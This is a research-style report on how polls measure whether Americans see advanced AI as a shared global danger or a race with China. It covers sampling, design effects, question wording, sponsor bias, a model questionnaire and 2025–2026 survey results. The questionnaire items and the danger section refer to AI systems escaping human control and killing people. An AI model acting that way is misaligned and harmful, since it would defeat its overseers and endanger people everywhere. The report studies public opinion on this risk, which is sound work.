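# Measuring whether publics and elites see AI as a shared threat or a rivalry

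## The two ways of seeing AI, and what a survey can show

People usually see the international stakes of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in one of two ways, or both. The shared-threat view is that advanced AI endangers all countries, whoever builds it. The rivalry view is that the main danger or prize in AI lies in which country leads. Polling firms, universities and campaign groups now measure both beliefs. Their findings bear on whether rival governments could agree to slow the technology down, and whether their citizens would support such an agreement.

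People who see AI as a shared threat fear that very capable AI systems could escape human control and harm people on a large scale. The Associated Press story *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes this as a former theme of science fiction that has become a more pressing concern. A system that escaped its developers in one country would threaten people in every other country too. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao, writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, adds more familiar dangers that cross borders: AI-assisted cyberattacks, misuse of biological knowledge, and a malfunction that a suspicious government mistakes for an attack.

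The rivalry view starts from the contest between the United States and China. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) quotes President Donald Trump's claim that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence." Trump opposes a slowdown, arguing that China would gain from it.

A government might respond to the danger alone or together with rival countries. Unilateral restraint means that one country slows or limits its own AI development whatever others do. Mutual restraint means that rival countries slow or limit AI development together, by treaty or informal understanding. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) drafted an ambitious version of mutual restraint in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their agreement would use legal bans and several layers of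 verification to stop research that leads toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

### The common-danger hypothesis

The common-danger hypothesis holds that rivals who come to see a technology as a threat to both will restrain it together, even while they compete over everything else. The usual precedent is the Cold War. Xiao points out that Washington and Moscow set up hotlines and agreed to arms control and confidence-building measures at the height of their hostility, and argues that China and the United States could begin the same way, with narrow technical exchanges and a channel for AI incidents. Xiao does not expect a grand bargain, because trust is too low. In Xiao's account, talk of a "race" keeps it low by making politicians who propose cooperation appear to be conceding advantage.

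A common danger leads to mutual restraint only if enough people hold several beliefs. They must think the danger is real and threatens both countries, not just the one that falls behind. They must also believe that joint limits would reduce the danger, and that the rival would keep to those limits or inspectors would catch it cheating. They must then care enough to accept the drawbacks of those limits. But fear can also lead people to support racing. If uncontrolled AI would be a catastrophe, it may seem vital that the more careful country develops advanced AI first, and it is easy to believe that one's own country is the careful one. Researchers need evidence about attitudes to find out whether fear of AI more often restrains the race or speeds it up.

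Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) argue in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, a study from the research organisation RAND, that public views are likely to shape whether international AI governance is politically feasible and how legitimate it seems. People who want oversight but distrust the body that provides it may resist even a technically sound scheme. Scher and colleagues believe their proposed agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but say the political will to adopt it does not yet exist.

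Political will also depends on elites, meaning the people who make such decisions or have unusual influence over them: heads of government, officials, legislators, company heads and scientists. Pollsters can seldom draw a random sample of them, so evidence about their views comes largely from speeches, votes and signatures. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists some signatories to one appeal against superintelligence, including the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and the former US national security adviser Susan Rice. Such a list shows that some elites hold the shared-threat view, but not how many do.

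### Holding both views at once

Many Americans appear to see AI as both a common danger and a race, so a single scale running from one to the other would misrepresent their views. Sargent and colleagues surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025. Some 78% rated the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable AI systems at 6 or more out of 10, and 72% did the same for American leadership in AI. Because these figures add up to 150%, at least half of respondents must have rated both at 6 or more. Wanting oversight is not quite the same as believing that AI endangers every country, but it is a fair stand-in, and the overlap is too large to be explained by how the questions were worded.

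The two attitudes also predict different choices. Sargent and colleagues asked whom people would trust most to manage and operate advanced AI. They then used a regression to estimate how each attitude was linked to the answer, holding the other attitudes, age, income and sex constant. Their coefficients imply that each extra point on the importance of monitoring went with about 23% higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above". Each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership went with about 14% higher odds of choosing the US government, but had no detectable link to choosing the multinational partnership. If the two attitudes were opposite ends of one scale, more of one would mean less of the other, and this pattern would not appear.

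Even the rivalry view may take more than one question to measure, because wanting America to lead in AI and worrying that China might lead seem to have somewhat different causes. The correlation between the two answers was only 0.56, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), which draws on the same survey, found that people more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about China.

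Forced-choice questions hide how many people hold both views. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports for the polling firm Change Research that most voters want to protect America's lead and also want domestic safety rules, and that most pick the rules when they have to choose. Suppose such a question splits 60 to 40. It might be that 60% of people care only about safety and 40% only about winning, or that nearly everyone wants both, with a slight lean toward safety overall. An agreement that slowed the US and China equally and preserved the American lead would meet fierce opposition in the first case and very little in the second. Measuring the two views on separate scales can distinguish these cases.

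### Three readings of the polls

American polls on AI now have three sets of interpreters, and each can point to real numbers.

Campaigners for a halt see a mandate for a treaty in public opinion. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, makes much of this case in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). In its survey, 64% wanted companies either to hold off on superhuman AI until there is proof that people can control it safely, or never to build it at all. International scientific organisations ranked first among the bodies people wanted to decide AI's course. The Institute calls the result a "clear mandate" for caution and strong independent oversight. More recent polls support the campaigners' case. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026)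 reports that over half of voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI, and *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that about two thirds back a bill in Congress to pause AI and ban superintelligence.

This reading is weakest where it infers support for a treaty from support for a pause, because a person can favour an American pause without having thought about China. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) at the University of Maryland did ask about a treaty and found a bipartisan majority in favour, but that treaty would ban lethal autonomous weapons, which is much narrower than limiting AI development.

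Others read the surveys as a mandate to stay ahead in AI, but safely. In an October 2025 report, RAND asked whether the public shares the White House's view of AI as a contest the country must win, and answered with "a resounding yes". The AI Policy Institute, which polls on AI regulation and presses for it, found support for safety rules. In its *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), likely voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. Mark Beall, of the allied AI Policy Network, said in the institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) that the technology needs safeguards and "cannot fall into the wrong hands". On this reading, the public wants rules but doesn't want to stop AI development. But when the same June poll offered voters only a temporary ban or no rules, they chose the ban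 by 63% to 17%. And because a domestic ban is a different proposal from a pact that also binds China, voters' preference for safety standards over a ban is little evidence of how they would view such a pact.

The third group of interpreters doubts that there is any mandate, and sees weakly held opinions that leaders can change. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll for The Argument in which 27% of registered voters thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, while only 6% named AI among their two top issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction, or 25% of all voters polled, did not rank AI among their top two issues. Commenting on a survey in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), the political scientist Matt Levendusky says that concern crosses party lines and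 that the public "is waiting to see what politicians will do". Some years ago, America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling operation, advised its readers that the threat of Chinese leadership "can soften support" for restrictions on AI, though it conceded that rapid development was still a minority position.

Survey answers can shift even when people hold firm views. The AI Policy Institute found that 57% favoured banning a local data centre when the alternative was one without AI-specific rules, but only 38% did when the alternative came with safeguards. The wording of the ban was the same both times, but respondents were choosing between different options.

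The three readings lead to different predictions. If the public has given a mandate for a treaty, support for restraint should hold steady or grow when the proposed limits also bind China. If it has given a mandate to stay ahead, support should fall sharply once restraint means losing the American lead. If opinions are weakly held, answers should shift whenever a trusted leader takes a side. One percentage from one poll isn't enough to determine which reading is right, and the pollsters' methods further limit what can be concluded from it.

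### From a sample to a country

In September 2026 the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) interviewed 2,140 American adults about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the main finding in its title and gives a margin of sampling error of plus or minus 2.9 percentage points. The respondents came from AmeriSpeak, a probability panel whose members are recruited by random sampling and cannot sign up themselves. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, runs the recruitment. Other surveys use opt-in panels, which people join on their own initiative, often for small rewards. The YouGov (2026) polls for The Economist use one such panel, and Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) drew its 1,202 adults from several, run by commercial suppliers such as Cint and Dynata.

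Random recruitment gives pollsters a known link between the sample and the country, but many of the people they contact still don't answer. For a July poll, AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026) reports a household recruitment rate of 24.9% and a completion rate of 29.7% among invited panel members, which multiply to a cumulative response rate of 7.4%. If the people who answer differ from those who don't in ways that affect their views of AI, such as being more at ease with computers, even a probability panel will give inaccurate results.

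Pollsters correct for some of this by weighting. If young men make up a smaller share of the sample than of the population, each young man's answers count for more. RAND's panel uses a method called raking, which adjusts the weights to match census figures on one set of traits, then on the next, and repeats until all of them fit. In the Maryland survey the weights ran from 0.13 to 2.36, so one respondent could count for 18 times as much as another. Weighting can correct imbalances only in traits the pollster has measured. Opt-in polls depend on it more because their respondents aren't randomly selected.

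The margin of error describes how far a result would typically vary if the pollster repeated the random draw many times. For a simple random sample of n people in which a share p gives some answer, the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). It is widest when p is one half, where it equals 0.98/√n. For 2,140 people that is 0.98/46.3, or about 2.1 points, while AP-NORC reports 2.9 points.

The gap between the two margins reflects the design effect, the factor by which weighting and other features of the sampling increase the variance of an estimate compared with a simple random sample. Unequal weights reduce precision because a few heavily weighted people can swing the result. If half of a sample counts for 0.5 each and the other half for 1.5, the design effect is 1.25, and 2,000 interviews are as precise as 1,600 from a simple random sample. The margin grows with the square root of the variance,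 so AP-NORC's design effect is the square of the ratio of the two margins, (2.9/2.12)², or about 1.9. Its 2,140 interviews carry roughly as much information as 1,140 from a simple random sample.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) reports a design effect of 1.67 for its summer 2026 survey of 1,320 people, so readers can check its margin of error. The simple formula gives 2.70 points, and multiplying by the square root of the design effect gives 3.49, close to the published 3.48. Some pollsters leave out this adjustment. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the survey behind the Future of Life Institute's 64%, weighted its sample but reported the margin from the simple formula.

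| Poll | Respondents | Simple formula | Reported margin | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labow (AP-NORC, September 2026) | 2,140 | ±2.1 | ±2.9 | about 1.9 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center (June–July 2026) | 1,320 | ±2.7 | ±3.48 | 1.67 |
| AI Policy Institute (June 2026) | 1,007 | ±3.1 | ±4.2 | about 1.9 |
| Bryson Gillette (September–October 2025) | 2,000 | ±2.2 | ±2.2 | none applied |

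The Bryson Gillette survey is the most precise of the four by reported margin of error, although AP-NORC interviewed more people. With a design effect like AP-NORC's, the Bryson Gillette margin would be about 3 points.

Margins of error are larger for subgroups. In a May 2026 poll (AP-NORC, 2026), the margin was 3.8 points for all adults, but 5.9 for Republicans and 5.8 for Democrats. A gap between the parties is subject to both groups' errors, so it needs to exceed about 8 points (the square root of 5.9² + 5.8²) before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. These margins don't account for errors caused by loaded questions or by respondents who have never considered the subject. For an opt-in panel, the margin also assumes that the weighted volunteers behave like a random sample.

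In random assignment, which is separate from random sampling, the pollster divides respondents into groups by chance and gives each group a different text or question. AP-NORC uses a minor form of this when it shows half its respondents the answer options in reverse order. In a survey experiment, one group might read about a danger common to all countries and another about a race with China. Because chance alone decided who read which text, a gap between the groups' answers beyond sampling error can be attributed to the text. The average gap is the treatment effect. With 1,000 people in each group and no design effect, its margin of error is about 4.4 points. An opt-in panel works for this because the comparison is between people who all joined the same way. But the effect may be larger or smaller in the country as a whole if volunteers respond to such texts differently from other people.

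## Writing questions that separate shared threat from rivalry

Even a perfect sample gives a misleading result if one question combines several beliefs. An American who says that AI is dangerous may be thinking of a system that nobody can control, a criminal with a chatbot, or a Chinese military with better AI than the Pentagon's. Fear of an uncontrollable system reflects the shared-threat view and fear of the Chinese military reflects the rivalry view, but both lead to the same answer when the question only asks about "danger."

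### Five beliefs to keep apart

To tell the two views apart, a pollster has to measure at least five beliefs:

1. how grave the danger is, meaning how likely a disaster is and how much harm it would do
2. whom it threatens: one's own country, the rival, or everyone
3. where it comes from: AI itself, the people who use it, or a rival government that possesses it
4. how much it matters which country leads
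5. what governments should do

Likelihood and harm need separate questions, because someone can think a catastrophe is very unlikely but would do total damage if it happened. GovAI's *Appendix B*, the questionnaire for a survey by Zhang and Dafoe, separates them. Respondents chose one of seven bands, from under 5% to over 95%, for the chance of each risk occurring within ten years, or answered "I don't know". They then rated how large the damage would be. But the damage question already specified harm to several countries, so it can't identify people who expect the harm to stay in one country.

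Who gains from a joint slowdown depends largely on where the danger comes from. If AI itself is the danger, limits on both the United States and China protect both countries. An American who mainly fears a hostile government with a powerful tool has reason to want limits on China but none at home. A survey also needs a separate question about policy, because people who see the same danger can still favor different remedies.

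Respondents also need to know what "AI" refers to. Gallup held long interviews to learn how people understood its questions, and found that most respondents generally had chatbots in mind. An abstract definition of AI confused them more than it helped, so Gallup defined AI through familiar tools and uses. That won't work for systems more powerful than any now available, so a pollster asking about those has to describe what they could do.

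### Choosing the form of the question

A forced choice makes respondents set priorities, as governments must, but it measures support for each option only relative to the other. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), 71% of likely voters chose keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, while 17% chose giving developers the freedom to innovate. Someone who fears AI itself would also have rejected freedom for developers, so the 71% does not by itself show that most voters see AI as a rivalry.

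Separate ratings, like the 0-to-10 scales in RAND's survey, avoid this problem, but they let a respondent give every goal a 10 without giving anything up. Ratings are therefore suited to measuring beliefs, while support for policies is better measured by choices with a stated trade-off.

Offering "not sure" can shrink a majority without changing the balance of opinion much. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* reports that in the 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77% said companies should get AI right even if that slowed progress and 23% preferred rapid advance, which left no room for the undecided. In Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), 2,000 adults faced a similar choice, between more government oversight and faster progress, but could answer "unsure". Oversight won by 54% to 23%, with 23% unsure. Among those who took a side, 70% chose oversight, not far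 from 77%. The wording differed too, so the "unsure" option can't account for the whole gap.

Giving respondents arguments for and against a policy makes the question more like a real debate. The Program for Public Consultation presented five arguments on each side of a proposal to make new AI programs pass tests before use in areas such as banking and healthcare. Of its respondents, 83% found the first supporting argument convincing and 60% found the first opposing one convincing, so at least 43% found both convincing. After considering the arguments, 79% favoured the proposal. Support from people who have heard five opposing arguments is more impressive than support from people who have heard none, though these respondents had thought about the proposal for longer than most voters ever will.

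Arguments included in a survey question can also change what people are judging. The AI Policy Institute asked whether the United States should work with other countries on shared safety standards, and 55% said yes and 26% said no. The argument in favor was about coordinating with allies, and the argument against was that China would "continue developing AI without restrictions". Respondents were therefore considering a pact without China, and their answers are weak evidence of what they think about a pact that includes it.

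Earlier questions affect later ones. In the *National Tracking Poll* (2025), commissioned by the technology trade association TechNet, 1,978 registered voters chose between a single national AI policy and separate policies in 50 states, and 71% chose the national policy. They then spent a few minutes reading statements, nearly all of them favourable to national rules, including one that said fragmented state regulation would undermine American leadership in AI. Asked again, 75% chose the national policy. The rise was a modest four points, but TechNet led its summary with the 75% figure.

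Pollsters must also decide whether to name China. In TechNet's poll, 69% were concerned that "adversaries of the United States, like China" could be winning the AI race, and 69% were concerned that "other countries" were moving faster. The equal figures are weak evidence that the name made no difference, because the same people answered both questions, with the China version first, and many probably still had China in mind when they read "other countries". A fair test would give each wording to a random half of the sample. America's New Majority Project named the "Chinese Communist Party", asking whether its leadership in AI was a greater risk to American safety than rapid development at home. That name mixes feelings about communism with feelings about AI, and the question makes people rank two dangers they may fear equally.

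### Two questions from 2025

In December 2025, Fox News (2025) asked 1,001 registered voters what the top priority of US policy on AI development should be. Given two options, 19% chose "rapid advancement to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations", 80% chose "careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States", and 1% didn't know. Interviewers rotated the order of the options, which is good practice.

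The options differ in pace, purpose, geographic scope and whether they mention a rival. Voters who worry about job losses or fear that AI will escape control would choose careful development, and so might those who think careful engineering is how America will win. The 80% combines all these groups. Neither option fits someone with the shared-threat view well, because that person worries about risks everywhere and the careful option covers only the United States. The word "maintain" in the rapid option also implies an American lead, although only 48% of voters in TechNet's poll three weeks earlier thought the United States was ahead. And respondents had just answered questions on income inequality and on who should regulate AI, which turned their minds to domestic matters.

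The news report, *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025), altered the question a little further by changing the questionnaire's risks "within the United States" to risks "to the U.S." A Chinese cyberattack is a risk to the United States, but a voter might not have counted it among the risks of developing AI within the country.

Gallup asked its question in a survey it ran with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit concerned with American competitiveness in technology. The survey covered 3,128 adults in April and May 2025 (Uchida, 2025, *Key takeaways on Americans’ use and knowledge of and trust in AI*). In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall report that some 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Another 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if that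 meant reducing those rules, and 11% were unsure.

This is the better question, since both options state a drawback and respondents could say they were unsure. The result is also not what a sponsor devoted to competitiveness would probably hope for. The question still combines safety with data security, so a person who only wants companies to protect medical records would choose the same option as one who fears human extinction. The word "maintain" favours the status quo, because people can endorse keeping rules without wanting new ones. Vigers and Lall note that the poll did not cover which rules people had in mind.

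Gallup's question doesn't mention foreign competition, so the 80% who chose the safety rules cannot be counted as opposing an AI race. In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59% of adults held both opinions. That is nearly three quarters of those who chose the safety rules.

Neither pollster told respondents what China would do if America slowed down, and mutual restraint depends on China's response. Some of the 19% who chose rapid advancement in the Fox News poll might accept a slowdown that also bound China, while some of the 80% want rules at home but would reject any deal with Beijing. Support for a joint slowdown could therefore be higher or lower than 80%. The question in the Swartz poll for Change Research did mention that America might lose its lead to China, but it still measured support for unilateral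 restraint.

Gallup came closer to the right design on another subject, AI-enabled autonomous weapons. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 39% supported American development of these weapons and 48% opposed it. When Gallup asked people to suppose that other nations had developed them first, 53% were in favour and 32% against. Readers could not have predicted the size of that shift from the first question alone.

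### Agreeable respondents and interested sponsors

Some respondents agree with almost any statement, a tendency called acquiescence, which inflates support for whatever the statement favours. A pollster can estimate it by giving half the sample a statement and the other half its opposite. Suppose a share *a* of people agree with everything, and a share *p* of the rest hold the view stated. Then *a* + (1 − *a*)*p* will agree with the statement and *a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*) with its opposite, and the two shares add to 1 + *a*. If 70% agree that the country should slow AI down and 45% agree that it should not, *a* is 0.15. Support for slowing down among people who answered sincerely is then (0.70 − 0.15)/0.85, or about 65%.

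This correction can't be made without the reversed half. In TechNet's poll, 69% agreed that a single national standard was important so that companies had clear rules and the country stayed competitive. A month later, in the *National Tracking Poll* (2026) from Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the large technology companies, 69% agreed that AI would eliminate or reduce job opportunities. People can sincerely believe both, but part of each figure probably comes from a tendency to agree with whatever statement is presented.

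TechNet's statement is also double-barrelled, meaning that it combines two claims but allows only one answer. A voter who wants clear rules but doesn't care about competitiveness can't say so. Safety campaigners make the same mistake. The AI Policy Institute asked voters whether they agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should ensure the risk is addressed, and 84% agreed. It is unclear from the result how many accept the risk but distrust Congress, or merely think Congress should look into it. In a June 2024 poll by the same institute, reported by TIME, the "careful controlled approach" meant keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries. Three quarters of each party preferred it to racing to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Because the careful option mentioned foreign adversaries, a voter who sees AI as a rivalry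 could choose it for that reason.

Sponsors rarely need to falsify anything, because they choose the questions. The clearest comparison comes from a domestic dispute over preemption, a proposal for Congress to stop states from passing their own AI laws. Three groups with a stake in the outcome polled on it in November 2025. TechNet wanted a national standard, while the progressive group Demand Progress (*National AI Toplines*, 2025) and the Institute for Family Studies, a family-policy group (*Poll*), opposed preemption.

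| Sponsor | Choice put to voters | National rules only | States may act | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet | One national policy, or 50 states with their own policies | 71% | 29% | not offered |
| Demand Progress | States should not, or should, be allowed to make their own AI laws | 35% | 52% | 12% |
| Institute for Family Studies | Support or oppose blocking state AI rules through a military spending bill | 19% | 57% | 24% |

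TechNet's phrase "50 individual states" makes state laws sound chaotic, and its question doesn't offer the compromise of a national minimum that states may add to. When Demand Progress offered that compromise in another question, 53% chose it and 34% wanted a single standard that states could not exceed. Many of the 53% would presumably have chosen the "national policy" in TechNet's poll. The Institute for Family Studies asked about a provision in a military spending bill, so its 57% includes people who dislike attaching unrelated measures to such bills. Each sponsor published its result as the public's view of the issue.

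The same incentives now operate in elections. WYSU (2026) reports that Leading the Future, a political spending group funded mainly by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reports that the group and its safety-minded rival, Public First, each polled one New York primary, and only Public First's poll had its favoured candidate ahead. A sponsor's assurance that its questions are fair is also weak evidence that they are. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* describes the institute's questions as neutrally worded, but also recalls its public warnings against preemption. The wording may be neutral, but readers need the full questionnaire to judge that.

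### A model questionnaire

The eight questions below are written for American respondents; a pollster in China would swap the countries. Everyone first reads this description: "Some companies are trying to build AI systems that could do almost any job done at a computer better than people can, and could work for months without supervision. We will call this advanced AI."

Questions 1 to 4 begin "In the next 20 years, how likely is it that an advanced AI system...". Respondents answer from 0 (impossible) to 10 (certain) or choose "not sure".

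1. built in the United States will escape human control and kill large numbers of people in the United States?
2. built in the United States will escape human control and kill large numbers of people in China?
3. built in China will escape human control and kill large numbers of people in the United States?
4. built in China will follow its government's orders and kill large numbers of people in the United States?

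Question 5 also uses a scale from 0 to 10, or "not sure".

5. How important is it to you that the United States has more advanced AI than China?

Questions 6 to 8 begin "Would you support or oppose a five-year US ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's...". Respondents can support, oppose or say they are not sure.

6. whether or not China adopted the same ban?
7. if China adopted the same ban?
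8. if China adopted the same ban and inspectors could check that both countries obeyed it?

The first four questions all describe mass death, so people rate only how likely it is. Questions 1 and 2 differ in who the victims are, and questions 1 and 3 differ in which country builds the system. Questions 3 and 4 differ only in the cause, which is a system that nobody controls in question 3 and one that a rival government controls in question 4. A pollster with room for a ninth question could repeat question 3 but have criminals use the system. A person's first five answers, read together, give the following patterns.

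| View | AI escapes control (1–3) | Chinese government uses AI (4) | American lead (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared threat | all high and close together | no higher than 1–3 | low or middling |
| Rivalry | all low | high, or | high |
| Both | all high and close together | any | high |
| Fear of Chinese AI only | 3 high, 1 and 2 low | usually high | usually high |
| Neither | all low | low | low |

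Ordinary polls are most likely to misclassify people who fear only Chinese AI. These people believe that AI could escape and kill on a large scale, so a poll with a single question about catastrophe would count them as seeing AI as a shared threat. But they expect only China to lose control of its AI, and may see that as a reason for America to develop AI faster.

Support for question 6 indicates willingness to accept unilateral restraint. A person who opposes 6 but supports 7 would accept restraint only if China participates, and one who supports only 8 also wants proof of compliance. Supporting 6 and opposing 7 makes no sense, because 6 already covers the case in which China joins. The share of respondents who do this roughly indicates how many are answering carelessly.

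Analysts should sort people into views by questions 1 to 5 alone. If they counted support for a joint ban as a sign of the shared-threat view, they would inevitably find that people with this view support joint bans. The cut-off for a "high" rating is arbitrary, so they should check that their findings hold with cut-offs of 6, 7 and 8. The policy questions include no arguments, because the usual argument against restraint, that China will race ahead, contradicts the condition in questions 7 and 8.

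People who see three nearly identical policy questions in a row may adjust their later answers to fit the first. If the questions appear in random order, the analyst can check for this by comparing only the first answer each person gave. With 2,000 respondents, about 667 would see each version first, and the gap between two versions would have a margin of error of about 5.4 points before any design effect. Anyone who repeats the module in a later year should keep its wording and its place in the survey, as Pew Research Center advises for tracking change. If the module followed questions about Chinese espionage one year and questions about chatbots the next, a change in the answers might come from those earlier questions.

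## What Americans say about AI danger, its pace and the lead over China

Several pollsters asked Americans about advanced AI in September 2026, during an unusually public quarrel over whether to slow it down. Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that a researcher left the AI company Anthropic that month and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the leading American AI companies to slow down together, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea. Polls from earlier in 2026, and one from 2025, help show how much that month's news affected the September answers.

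### Danger

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults released on 30 September, found that 73% were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

Public First, a London polling firm unconnected with the American political group of the same name, surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico on 13–15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% considered it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Landymore reports that another 22% saw a very small risk or none.

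Politico added the first three groups together and described the total, 63%, as people who see a "real possibility" of AI destroying humanity. Whether that is fair depends on what people mean by a moderate risk. Without those who called the risk moderate, the figure is 37%, almost the same as Quinnipiac's 38% who were very concerned. In the poll for The Argument described earlier, 27% of registered voters thought extinction likely. Most Americans take the danger seriously, but only a minority think extinction likely. These results are compatible because people can worry about a disaster they don't expect.

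The questions in all three polls were about humanity as a whole, so they come closer to measuring the shared-threat view than questions about risks to the United States. But they don't show where people think the danger comes from. Quinnipiac asked about that separately and found that 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. 2% volunteered that there would be no harm, and 12% had no opinion.

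The 52% could include people who fear the Chinese military or criminals anywhere, and the 33% leaves out people who feared both dangers but chose misuse. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reports that most Americans worry AI models will act on their own to harm people.

Public opinion of AI was already worsening before the September warnings. Gallup's 2026 survey with Bentley University found that Americans had cooled toward AI after two years of warming to it. Quinnipiac University's earlier poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in March, found more concern than excitement about AI, and a slight majority who thought it was developing faster than they had expected. By the end of September, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% thought the opposite, and these figures had changed little since March. Fear of extinction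 could still have risen sharply that month, since a question about daily life would not necessarily capture it.

### Pace, and what counts as a pause

The AP-NORC poll of 24–28 September found that 64% of adults said AI in the United States is developing too fast, while 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow (Associated Press story in Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). But in another September poll, only half of voters thought AI was moving too fast (Gold, *The public wants a say in AI development*, 2026). The samples may explain part of the gap, since voters are older on average than all adults, and AP-NORC found people over 60 less concerned about the pace than people under 30.

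People who think AI is moving too fast may want very different remedies. Quinnipiac gave respondents four options for what AI companies in the United States should do. Some 30% wanted the companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or gave no answer. CBS News likewise concluded that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

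In Politico's poll, which offered a starker choice, 48% agreed that AI is "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue because of the benefits advanced AI could bring.

Support for a halt was higher still in the Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 adults, conducted from 29 September to 5 October 2025, in which 64% favoured an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe. The same percentage thought superhuman AI should not be built until it is proven safe, or should never be built.

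| Poll | Form of halt | Main alternative | Support for halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute (autumn 2025) | Immediate pause until AI is proven safe | None; people judged slower development separately | 64% |
| Politico (September 2026) | Pause, because AI is already good enough | Continue, for the benefits | 48% |
| Quinnipiac University (September 2026) | Stop until safety can be evaluated | Slow down | 30% |

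The alternatives changed from one poll to the next, so the table does not show that support fell over the year. A halt did worst when people could choose a slowdown instead. Many of Politico's 48% would probably have accepted a slowdown had the poll offered one.

The Institute sponsored the survey and is a campaigning group, so its figures deserve a closer look. It described terms such as "superhuman AI" to respondents and asked about both benefits and risks. In the survey, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 12% opposed strong regulation. Since 64% supported an immediate pause, at least 37% must have supported both slow development and a pause. These respondents are probably expressing a general wish for caution, so it would be rash to count all of them as supporters of a halt.

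Quinnipiac, an independent pollster, later found similar support for slowing down. Its two cautious options add up to 77%, close to the Institute's 73%. The Institute's survey came almost a year before the warnings of September 2026, so those warnings can't have created the wish for slower development. The Institute's 64% for a pause is less reliable, because "until proven safe" is an attractive condition and few people want to be on record as favouring unsafe technology.

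The Institute also asked about "expert-level" AI, which is less advanced than superhuman AI. About 17% thought nobody should ever develop it, and 40% wanted a halt until developers prove it safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted either kind of AI as quickly as possible, but around half expected companies to build it quickly and with minimal safeguards. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reports in its fuller results that a majority expected someone to build superhuman AI eventually, so respondents who endorsed a pause often didn't expect one to happen.

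Quinnipiac also found that 86% favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, while 9% were opposed. Distrust of the industry may have enlarged that majority. In the poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 3% had a lot.

Like the Fox News and Gallup questions, Quinnipiac's question about pace left out what China would do, so the 77% can't be counted as support for a joint slowdown.

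### The American lead, and China in general

Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults on 22–28 June 2026 and asked how important, if at all, it is for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Some 22% said it was extremely important and 21% very important, which gives the 43% in Pew's summary. Another 34% said it was somewhat important, 13% not too important and 9% not at all important.

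That 43% rises to 77% when Pew's "somewhat important" answers are included, close to the 79% who told Gallup in 2025 that it was important for America to have more advanced AI than other countries. The two polls are therefore no evidence that Americans lost interest in leading between 2025 and 2026. Most Americans can want to lead in AI while fewer than half think leading is very important.

AP-NORC asked about competition as one of several priorities for the US government's approach to AI. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting American workers. About half rated promoting innovation that highly. Competing with other countries like China ranked last of the six priorities that Fortune reported, but people rated each one separately, and nearly half still considered it extremely or very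 important.

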